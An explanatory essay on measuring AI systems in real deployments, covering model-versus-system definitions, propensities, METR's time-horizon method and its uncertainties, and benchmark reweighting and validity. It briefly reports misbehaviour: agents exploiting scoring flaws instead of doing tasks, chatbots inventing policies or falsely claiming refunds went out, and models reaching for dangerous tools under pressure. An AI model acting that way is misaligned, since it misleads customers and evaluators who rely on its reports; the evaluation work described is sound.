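# Measuring the capabilities and risks of AI systems in the settings where they are used

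## What does it mean to measure an AI system for a particular use?

AI evaluation means testing AI systems and observing their use to find out what they do, how well they do it, and with what consequences. Much of the research compares AI models on general tests. Evaluation for a particular use is meant to help someone decide whether a system is good enough and safe enough for a given job, for given people and under given rules. A score on a general test is often only a small part of the evidence for that decision.

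An online shop, for example, might want an AI assistant to handle refund requests. The shop pays a developer for access to a language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. The shop then writes instructions for the model (be polite, follow the refund rules, pass disputes to staff), connects it to the rules and the order records, adds a filter that blocks card numbers, and puts a chat window on its website. The first version of the assistant only answers questions, but a later version can also issue refunds.

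### The model and the system

The shop pays for a trained network, called the *model*. Its customers interact with an *AI system*, which is the model together with its instructions, data sources, tools, filters and interface. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between the two unclear in many of them. They define the model as its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also known as weights) and the architecture needed to run them. To decide whether an element belongs to the model, they check whether the system needs it to produce outputs, whether training changed it, and whether it normally stays fixed after release.

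The shop's standing instructions, called the *system prompt*, can change the assistant's answers a great deal. Neither these instructions nor the file of refund rules contains trained parameters, so both belong to the system and not to the model. A customer's message is only input, so it belongs to neither the system nor the model.

The distinction between a model and the system built around it can affect who is held responsible when something goes wrong. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an app named AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the developers rather than the underlying model, because the parts they had added led the model to produce the material. The distinction also matters for measurement. If the shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14 and updates the rules file, the system has changed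 even though the model has not, so last month's test results are for the old system.

The version that can send money is an *agent*, a system that takes actions as well as producing text. The European Commission expects the EU AI Act's rules for AI systems to cover agents, since they usually have some kind of interface.

### Capability, risk and tendency

*Capability* means what a system can do under stated conditions. *Risk* means the probability of a harm combined with its severity, as in the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines risk more broadly, including good consequences as well as bad ones. The narrower definition is more useful here.

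A system's risk can change with its use even when its capability stays the same. Language models sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as truths, a fault called *hallucination*. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (Singapore AISI, 2026) describes how this fault appears in different products. A general chatbot may give the wrong date for a treaty, while a customer-service assistant may invent a refund policy. A system that can act may make a wrong payment, or say that a refund has gone out when none has.

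A real case of a made-up policy involved Air Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on the airline's website while booking a flight after his grandmother's death. Its answer was that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after booking. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), employees later told him that the airline did not allow this. The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It awarded him $650.88 in damages, as CTV News reported in *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

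Some invented figures show what changes when the refund assistant gains the power to pay. Suppose one conversation in 200 contains a false statement about the rules, and the shop has 10,000 conversations a month. That makes 50 misinformed customers, and staff may catch most of the errors when those customers come to claim. Now let the assistant send the money itself. If each of the 50 false statements leads to a payment of £60 that the shop does not owe, the shop loses £3,000 a month, and no employee stands between the error and the bank. The model is the same and so is the error rate. (In practice the rate would probably move too, since the new version needs new instructions and new tools.)

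Such errors can also result from a system's *propensity*, which is researchers' term for what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. For example, an assistant may apply every written rule correctly but, when a customer asks about something the rules do not cover, answer confidently instead of passing the question to staff.

The two need different mathematics. With a capability, more is better. Test theory commonly writes the chance of success on a question as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the ability of whoever takes the test, b is the difficulty of the question, a sets how sharply the chance rises, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A tendency can do damage in both directions, so Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, multiply two such curves, one rising past a lower limit l and the other falling past an upper limit u:

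P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the peak of the curve to 1. The paper's example is a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 (worth $15 on average) and a 1% chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). A very cautious system takes the first option and a reckless one takes the third. Only a system between these extremes takes the second, which has the highest average value.

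One of the four tendencies measured is ultracrepidarianism, the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. A refund assistant with too much of it makes up policies, while one with too little saves no work because it refers every customer to a human.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave twelve language models system prompts in seven grades, ranging from one extreme of each tendency to the other. In most cases the measured tendency followed the prompt closely. A developer's measurements may therefore not hold for the shop's system, because the prompt is part of that system and the shop can shift a tendency with a few sentences of its own, perhaps without noticing.

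Knowing about tendencies also slightly improved forecasts of which questions a model would get right. Half of the 360 questions used had no answer in the accompanying text. For models with neutral prompts, forecasts based on the abilities each question demanded scored 0.673, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Also accounting for how far each question invited overreach raised the score to 0.689.

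Buying a more capable model does not solve the problem either. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models turn to dangerous tools under pressure, found that a model's general capability was largely unrelated to its tendency to behave safely.

### The deployment context

The established definition of context comes from ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), an international standard on usability. It defines the context of use as the "combination of users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment". The environment includes technical, physical, social, cultural and organisational surroundings. NIST repeats this wording in its glossary for AI testing and adds that context can include how a system and other systems depend on each other. *Deployment context* has the same meaning here.

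For the refund assistant, the users are customers, including some who are angry, some who write in a second language and some who request refunds they may not be owed. Their goal is to get their money back, while the shop's goal is to pay only what it owes. The resources include the order records and whichever staff are on shift to take over difficult cases. The environment includes consumer law and the rush of returns after Christmas.

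ISO adds that usability "is not an attribute of a product", because it arises only when particular people use the product for particular purposes. Whether an AI system is safe or worth having also depends on who uses it and for what. A finding is about a system in a particular context, so if a pharmacy adopts the shop's assistant, much of the testing has to be repeated.

Evaluators can gather evidence in several ways. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) arranges many of them on a spectrum from a system's immediate outputs, through changes in how people work, to long-term effects on organisations and society. *Benchmarks*, which measure immediate outputs, are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models or systems. The shop could make a small one from 500 past refund questions and their correct answers. In *red teaming*, people or programs deliberately try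 to make a system fail, for instance by talking the assistant into refunding goods the customer never bought. In a *field test*, people use the system for realistic tasks in realistic conditions. An *uplift study* is an experiment that compares what people achieve with the system to what they achieve without it, or with a different one. The shop could use one to find out whether staff settle disputes faster with the assistant's help. *Monitoring* takes place after launch, through logs, complaints and incident reports, and can detect slow changes that a single test would miss.

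### Who needs which evidence

Which measurements are worth making depends on the decision they will inform, and different parties face different decisions. For organizations deploying a system, *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) lists how to design a pilot, whether to go ahead, what threshold to set for scaling up, and whether to take the system out of service.

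| Party | What it has to decide | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Whether to release a new version, and what to fix first | Benchmark and red-teaming results that allow comparison with the old version |
| The shop | Whether to launch, whether to let the assistant make payments, when to withdraw it | Error rates on its own rules and customers, staff time spent on corrections, the cost of wrong payments |
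| Regulator | Whether a firm has met its duties, and whether to step in | Test records, complaints and incidents, in a form that permits comparison between firms |
| Customer | Whether to act on an answer or ask a person | How reliable the assistant is on that kind of question, and how to reach staff |
| People affected who never use it | Whether to object or seek redress | Who bears the cost of errors and of changes to the service |

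The first two parties are not always separate. Under the EU AI Act, a *provider* develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name, while a *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. A shop that assembles its own assistant may well be both, in which case it cannot leave all the testing to its supplier.

People who never use the chat window are easy to forget because they don't appear in its logs. They include the employee who takes a call from a customer to whom the chatbot made a false promise in writing, and the customer who prefers the telephone and now waits longer because the shop has cut its phone staff. ISO counts damage to anyone with a stake in a system as harm from its use, whether or not they use it themselves. Schwartz and colleagues suggest deliberately recruiting non-users into tests and giving their responses extra weight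 in the analysis.

A figure that is useful to one party can be nearly useless to another. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) gives the example of an "11% hallucination rate". A developer can use this figure to check whether the next version hallucinates less. A shop that uses the system needs to know 11% of what, for whom and under which conditions. If most of the errors concern the history of the brand, the shop can probably accept them. If most occur when customers with poor English ask about faulty goods, the shop has a legal problem and a fairness problem that the average doesn't show.

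### Abstract, contextual and systematic evidence

Schwartz and Waters sort what evaluators can learn into three kinds. They are building a forum for large studies of AI in use, so they have an interest in the kind it would produce, but the categories are useful no matter who does the evaluation.

Abstract evidence concerns what a model can do in principle. It comes from benchmarks and similar tests, and has been compared to a laboratory result. In the shop example, it might be a finding that a model correctly applies written rules to nearly all of the invented purchases in a standard set.

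Contextual evidence describes what happened in one setting, much like a medical case report. It comes from pilots, audits, usability studies and incident reports. During a pilot, for example, the shop might find that customers paste the assistant's answers into emails and demand that staff honour them, a problem nobody had thought to test for.

Systematic evidence, like evidence in epidemiology, covers what happens across many organisations and over time. It would show whether such assistants save staff time or create rework, whether employees lose skills by relying on them, and which groups benefit and which face new risks.

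Schwartz and Waters illustrate the difference with a field study of generative AI in the workplace. The researchers observed employees juggling several AI-assisted tasks, taking on broader jobs, and doing more intense and fragmented work, whereas a manager looking only at capability scores might have expected them to save some time. The finding is contextual, and only systematic evidence can settle whether it holds in other workplaces.

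The same method can yield different kinds of evidence. Schwartz and Waters classify automated red teaming of a model as abstract evidence and red teaming in a particular setting as contextual evidence. The kinds differ more clearly in when they become available. The shop can look up abstract evidence before it signs a contract, and a pilot will give it contextual evidence within weeks. Systematic evidence has to be gathered from many shops over many months, so the first shops to deploy an assistant have to decide without it.

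## Why does measurement fall behind development?

A demanding test of an AI system can take many months to build, and developers now release new models every few months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, as Ajeya Cotra pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Measurement falls behind partly because existing tests become too easy and harder ones take time and money. Evaluators also lack access and staff, systems change after testing, and few organisations have a strong reason to pay for tests.

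### Saturation

A test can compare models only within a limited range of ability. The research group Epoch AI explains in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, while a good model and an excellent one both score 100%. Models improve quickly, so they don't stay within that range for long. A test reaches *saturation* when systems score so high that it no longer separates them or shows the limit of what they can do.

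For safety, the more serious loss is the upper limit on what a model can do. If a model fails every task in a hard set, its developer can argue that it could not do anything harder, including something dangerous. Once the model passes every task, the score shows only the minimum it can do, so the developer can no longer make that argument. Developers have already had to make decisions without such a limit. OpenAI could not prove that GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent would help someone create biological weapons, but it could not rule it out either, so it released them with extra safeguards, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

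### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tests what AI agents can do on their own. Its best-known measure, the *time horizon*, shows saturation in detail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in time a human expert needs, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. The agent usually works several times faster than the expert.

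The 2026 suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program could score each one. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. These times are the *human baseline*. Where METR had no reliable times, it used estimates.

Each agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. A METR research note of March 2026 gives the formula:

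P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the S-shaped curve that test theory uses for capability, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty.

When β is 1, the odds of success are simply h to t. An agent with a four-hour horizon then has odds of 4 to 1 on a one-hour task (80%), even odds on a four-hour task, and odds of 1 to 4 on a sixteen-hour task (20%). Turning the formula round gives the horizon for any reliability p:

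horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For the same agent, the 80% horizon is one hour and the 99% horizon is under two and a half minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A shop that lets its assistant pay refunds probably cares much more about the 99% figure than the 50% one.

A model's success rate can vary widely across tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Readers can't tell from the horizon which tasks fall into which group.

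### Why the estimates became unreliable above 16 hours

To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time (its time horizon), evaluators need both shorter and longer tasks. By early 2026, METR was running out of longer ones. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published that January, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, with human completion times for only five of them. No task was longer than 30 hours. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Cotra, who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, when METR added results for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

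When an agent fails few long tasks, its time horizon (the task length at which its success curve crosses 50%) depends largely on the rest of the curve. The METR note describes how occasional failures on tasks that take a person only a few minutes can lengthen the horizon, because they flatten the curve, which then crosses 50% later. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

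Other reasonable choices, such as which tasks to include, matter almost as much. Excluding the public tasks, which are about 15% of the total, lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of research tasks on which the model did well. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

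The human completion times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest times in noisy data tend to be overestimates, so this noise probably inflates the highest horizons. Correcting for it might lower them by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. However, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) counted people's failed attempts as well as their successes, which raised horizons by 28 to 47%.

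### The cost of harder tasks

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks. Suppose METR wanted 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two human baselines per task:

2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 expert hours

That is 80 working weeks, which would cost $640,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. This excludes the cost of designing tasks, checking them and paying for failed attempts. Even with two baselines per task, about one task in five would have a recorded time that was wrong by more than a factor of two, according to METR's model of the noise.

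*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons in METR's latest data double about every 3.6 months, which means they grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). A suite that takes a year to build therefore needs tasks about ten times longer than those that would have been hard enough at the start. The 32-hour tasks become 320-hour tasks, and the baselines take 32,000 hours. To stay useful for another year after that, the suite needs tasks ten times longer again.

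The multiplier depends heavily on the doubling time. The first three rates below come from *Time Horizon 1.1*.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in task length over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original suite | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, enlarged suite | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024, enlarged suite | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

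Some of the variation comes from the tasks rather than the models. For the period since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the original task suite and 131 days on the enlarged one. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

### Calendar time, staff and access

Hiring more experts doesn't reduce the time it takes to complete a single long task. METR wants each task to be a coherent piece of work that people can't easily divide among themselves, such as debugging a complex system where each repair reveals the next fault. A 320-hour task takes one person eight weeks of full-time work, however many colleagues are working on other tasks.

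Running a finished suite of tasks is also slow. METR needs at least one to two weeks for each model. Staff first set up access and study how the model behaves. They then choose a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and adjust it on a small practice set so that the model doesn't fail for irrelevant reasons. Next they launch six runs of each task. These could in theory finish in a day, but some have to start again because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. Finally, staff look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Language models and keyword searches flag some of the suspicious runs, several people review them, and METR rescores where necessary.

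METR has limited staff, so it does not measure every model. On its page, it named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon estimate, and it warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models. When METR enlarged its task suite, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

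Evaluators who do get access to a company may be unable to publish what they find. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Experiments with people have other difficulties. METR's uplift studies became less reliable when software developers held back work they expected AI to speed up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

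### Systems that change after the test

Even a quick, well-funded test measures only the system that evaluators tested, and a small change to that system can affect the result. When METR moved to new testing software, GPT-4o's horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Much of this could be due to chance, but METR found statistically significant drops in the task scores of GPT-4o and o3. It concluded that those two models had probably performed slightly better with the old scaffold.

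When a shop rewrites its AI assistant's instructions or connects a payment tool, it changes the system being measured. The supplier may also replace the model, and could easily do so before a three-month pilot ends.

### Who pays for tests

Whoever pays for a test often gets only a small part of the benefit, and economists expect markets to underfund goods of this kind. A developer that commissions a demanding safety test may have to delay a release, and gives critics and competitors results they can use against it. An evaluator that builds a good public test suite helps many others, but earns little from it and has to build a new one once models score near the maximum. A shop that uses an AI assistant has good reason to test it, but little reason to write up the results for other shops.

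Commercial secrecy adds to the problem. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." That reason is understandable and applies even to a company willing to give outsiders access. Better statistics and faster computers would not reduce this secrecy.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents evidence on public models' abilities in AI research and development. Its full title includes the claim that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The suite now includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*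 (Newsroom America, 2026). The exponential trend has continued. According to Faisal, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is roughly two and a half times the 16 hours at which the old suite became unreliable.

The models did worse on tasks that depend on judgment. In one trial they graded philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. In another they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reported that METR staff considered none of the designs useful. The same article said METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal wrote that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Newsroom America's two statements are consistent if a design can clear METR's bar without being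 useful to its staff, but Faisal's is hard to reconcile with the result for Opus 5.5. The accounts do support the conclusion that models became better at designing tests within a year and that the best of them are still close to the minimum standard.

The way developers train models could explain a weakness in judgment. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. But judgment is also harder to measure, because people have to score it and may disagree. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks that require judgment to remain difficult to establish. The apparent weakness is therefore less certain than the progress on software tasks, and nobody can yet say how fast it is shrinking.

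### Does an hour always mean the same thing?

METR's chart is easy to understand because it expresses ability in hours, but this also makes it easy to assume that equal multiples are equal steps. Going from 3 minutes to 30 looks like the same advance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models.

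METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f, the same for every model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βf(log t)

Here p is the chance of success and α is the model's ability. The flexible curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A 25-minute task in this suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one, so the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The flexible curve did better than the straight line on all twelve measures of accuracy when tested on tasks held back from the fitting.

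Most of that improvement came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the two approaches nearly agree, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. Their more serious worry is that nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours. If there is another flat stretch at, say, 100 to 1,000 hours, horizons could grow sharply with little gain in ability. On a steep stretch, real progress would barely lengthen them.

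Outside software, the time a task takes a human may be a poor guide to how difficult it is for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies that found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks and across a broad range of economically relevant work. The same could easily be true of refund questions. An employee might need two minutes to handle either a routine return or a disputed gift bought with a voucher, but the second could be far harder for the assistant.

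### The evaluation gap

Even an up-to-date test can mislead, because results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the *evaluation gap*. It is separate from the lag, and building tests faster would not solve it alone.

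METR's tasks show where such a gap can come from. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite criterion for success, whereas most jobs depend on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and other people. METR likens its human completion times to those of a new employee or freelancer with little context, and does not think an eight-hour horizon means that an AI can do an experienced professional's day of work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

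OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did less well on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to quantify the difference. At 80% reliability, the time horizons Naam derived from general capability scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated these horizons from other scores instead of using ones METR had measured, so an unknown share of the difference may come from the extrapolation.

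### Is the lag inevitable?

The pessimistic argument is that if agents' horizons grow tenfold in a year, and the work of timing people grows in proportion to task length, evaluators must spend ten times as much each year to keep up. In March 2026, Cotra doubted that her colleagues could create software tasks that would measure agents' true horizons through the end of the year.

METR's rebuilt suites are evidence against this, at least partly. After the January 2026 rebuild, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The November suite then extended well past the old 16-hour ceiling. But METR has extended its range by relying more on estimates of how long tasks take humans. The original suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and six of them had human baselines. The January suite had 31, and only five had baselines. Evaluators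 can keep adding longer tasks this way, but the human task times they measure against become less certain.

Automation could make hard tests less expensive to build, because models that are better at hard tasks might also be better at building such tests. METR already uses language models to help find cheating. The November trial suggests that good test design still needs people, though given the improvement over one year, this may not last. Even perfect automated design would not shorten the eight weeks a person needs for a 320-hour baseline. A model that writes the tests for its own successors may also overlook the same things they do, so its tests might not be an independent check.

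Rankings are more reliable than upper bounds. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), argues that a higher score is still decent evidence that one model is better than another, even when it cannot show by how much. Nguyen and Fithian's results fit this. When they rescaled each model's ability α and plotted it on its own, it matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is an exact fit). Trends can be reliable too. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. Epoch AI responds to saturation by combining many benchmarks into one index, but Nguyen and Fithian note that the resulting scale has no everyday meaning.

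A ranking is enough for a shop choosing between two suppliers, but not for a regulator who needs to know whether a model can help someone make a weapon, because the second-best model may also be capable of it. Rankings also stop working if the best models pass every test. More money and better methods could probably keep comparisons current, but evaluators will probably be unable to set firm upper bounds on what the strongest models can do while the length of the tasks that models can complete grows at anything like this pace.

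The refund assistant is easier to measure than the models METR tests, because its job does not become ten times harder every year. If every candidate model passes the shop's 500 refund questions, the shop can no longer use the test to choose between them, but the result may mean that they can all do the job. That depends on how well the questions represent what customers will ask.

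## When does a benchmark result hold for a particular use?

A benchmark score is an average over a mix of tasks, and a deployment usually has a different mix. Suppose a supplier tells a shop that its model answered 88% of refund questions correctly in a test. Four out of five test questions were routine, such as whether an item is still within the returns period, and the model got 95% of those right. The rest were disputes, such as a customer insisting that a parcel never arrived, and the model got 60% of those right. But the shop already has an online form for simple returns, so 70% of the people who open its chat window have a dispute.

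### Reweighting a score

When a test has several categories of task, its overall score is

S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ is the accuracy in the first category, w₁ is that category's share of the test, and the shares add up to 1. To estimate the score for its own customers, the shop keeps the accuracies and puts in its own shares, v₁ to vₙ:

S(shop) = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ

For the refund assistant, the two scores are:

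Test: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%

Shop: 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%

The model is the same, but wrong answers rise from 12 in every 100 to nearly 30.

The shop can do this only if the supplier publishes the accuracy for each category, because models with the same test score can perform differently in the shop. A model that gets every routine question and 40% of disputes right scores 88% on the test but would score 58% in the shop. A model that gets 85% of routine questions and every dispute right also scores 88% on the test but would score 95.5% in the shop.

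Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. In a 500-question test, only 100 questions would be about disputes, and the shop's estimate depends mostly on those. The 95% margin of error grows from about 2.6 percentage points for the test to about 6.8 for the shop, so the shop's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 77%.

The shop can estimate the share of each type of question from old emails and call records. These estimates are a forecast, because customers may ask a chatbot things they would never bother staff with. For every 10 percentage points that the share of routine questions falls below the forecast, overall accuracy drops by 3.5 points.

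### When reweighting fails

The formula assumes that disputes in the shop are as hard as disputes in the test. Test questions tend to contain everything needed for an answer, while real customers forget the order number or leave out embarrassing details. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which presents OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, reports an experiment on the effect of missing context. The researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. If vague questions lowered the assistant's accuracy on disputes from 60% to 45%, its overall accuracy in the shop would drop to 60%, and changing the weights in the formula could not have predicted this drop.

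If a kind of case is missing from the test, the shop has no accuracy figure for it to put into the formula. If 10% of the shop's chats concern gifts bought with vouchers and the test has no such questions, the shop can calculate only a range for overall accuracy, from about 63% if the assistant gets all of these wrong to 73% if it gets them all right. Gaps like this are common. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that 29 benchmarks covered 924 of the 18,797 tasks in a standard catalogue of American occupations, or about 5%. Mercor sells this kind of work and makes benchmarks. It also counted only public, unsaturated tests of agents, so all benchmarks together presumably cover more.

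Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Suppose a wrong answer to a routine question costs the shop £5 in staff time, and a wrong answer in a dispute costs £60. For every 1,000 conversations, the test's mix would produce 120 errors costing £5,000. The shop's mix would produce 295 errors costing £16,875, which is about 2.5 times as many errors and 3.4 times the cost. The shop can account for this by weighting each category by the cost of an error as well as by its share of conversations. That works less well when a few errors within a category are far worse than the rest. Expert graders judged about 3% of GPT-5's failures on GDPval to be catastrophic, a label that covered insulting a customer and recommending fraud. In a simple win rate, such a failure counts the same as a usable report that was slightly worse than the human's.

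### What reviews of benchmarks have found

Few benchmarks come with the information needed for reweighting. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model cut the list to 522. Twenty-nine experts then screened those by hand and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

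The review examined *construct validity*, meaning whether a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. About 78% of the papers defined that property, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. For 12% of them, the developers took all their questions from data that was easy to obtain, and for another 27% they took some of them from such data. Only 17% drew any of their questions at random from a defined set of possible tasks. Without such a set, the mix of questions depends largely on what data was available, and a deployer can't easily compare it with its own tasks. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

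One of the review's examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how the model will handle larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read the same paper in 46 cases, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The papers date from 2024 or earlier.

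In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's research centre reviewed about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later. They found the studies by starting with well-known critiques of benchmarks and following citations in both directions. The problems they list include biased data, poor documentation, test questions that leak into training data, and developers who game the results. Because they kept only studies that were mainly about the faults of benchmarks, their review is a good catalogue of what can go wrong but can't show how often it does.

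One review found that scores on safety benchmarks often rise and fall with a model's general capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the two traditional parts of *construct validity* to language models. Tests of the same property should agree with each other, and they should agree less with tests of other properties. A safety benchmark that closely follows general capability does badly on the second part, because a model could score higher by becoming more capable without becoming any safer.

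### Two tests built from paid work

Some newer benchmarks take their tasks from work that people are paid to do, which should make the scores easier to apply. The two best known gave very different results for the same models. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% against professionals on GDPval, but it completed 1.7% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced in the same month (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025).

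| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 tasks that professionals wrote, based on their own work, from 44 occupations | 240 projects, mostly past jobs that freelancers supplied |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average time for a human | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What evaluators decide | Which piece of work is better | Whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's |
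| Best score at launch | 47.6% wins or ties (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Later score | 74% wins or ties (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

The later GDPval score comes from Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, and the later one for the Remote Labor Index from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1% for the same model.)

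Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of tasks. OpenAI selected occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks were digital, and most of the resulting work is research and writing, which language models do well. The Remote Labor Index leans towards multimedia because evaluators must be able to judge the output in a web browser. Brand and Burnham also suggest the longer projects as a reason. But the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on those of its projects that took humans longer, so length is unlikely to be the main reason.

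What a result means also depends on how the benchmark is scored. An AI can lose a comparison with a human's work on GDPval and still have produced something useful. A second group of experts reviewed GPT-5's losses and rated 29% of them bad or catastrophic. They thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's in 23%, and acceptable but weaker in the rest. On the Remote Labor Index, work fails if evaluators think a client would reject it. Neither benchmark's score measures the share of a job that AI can take over.

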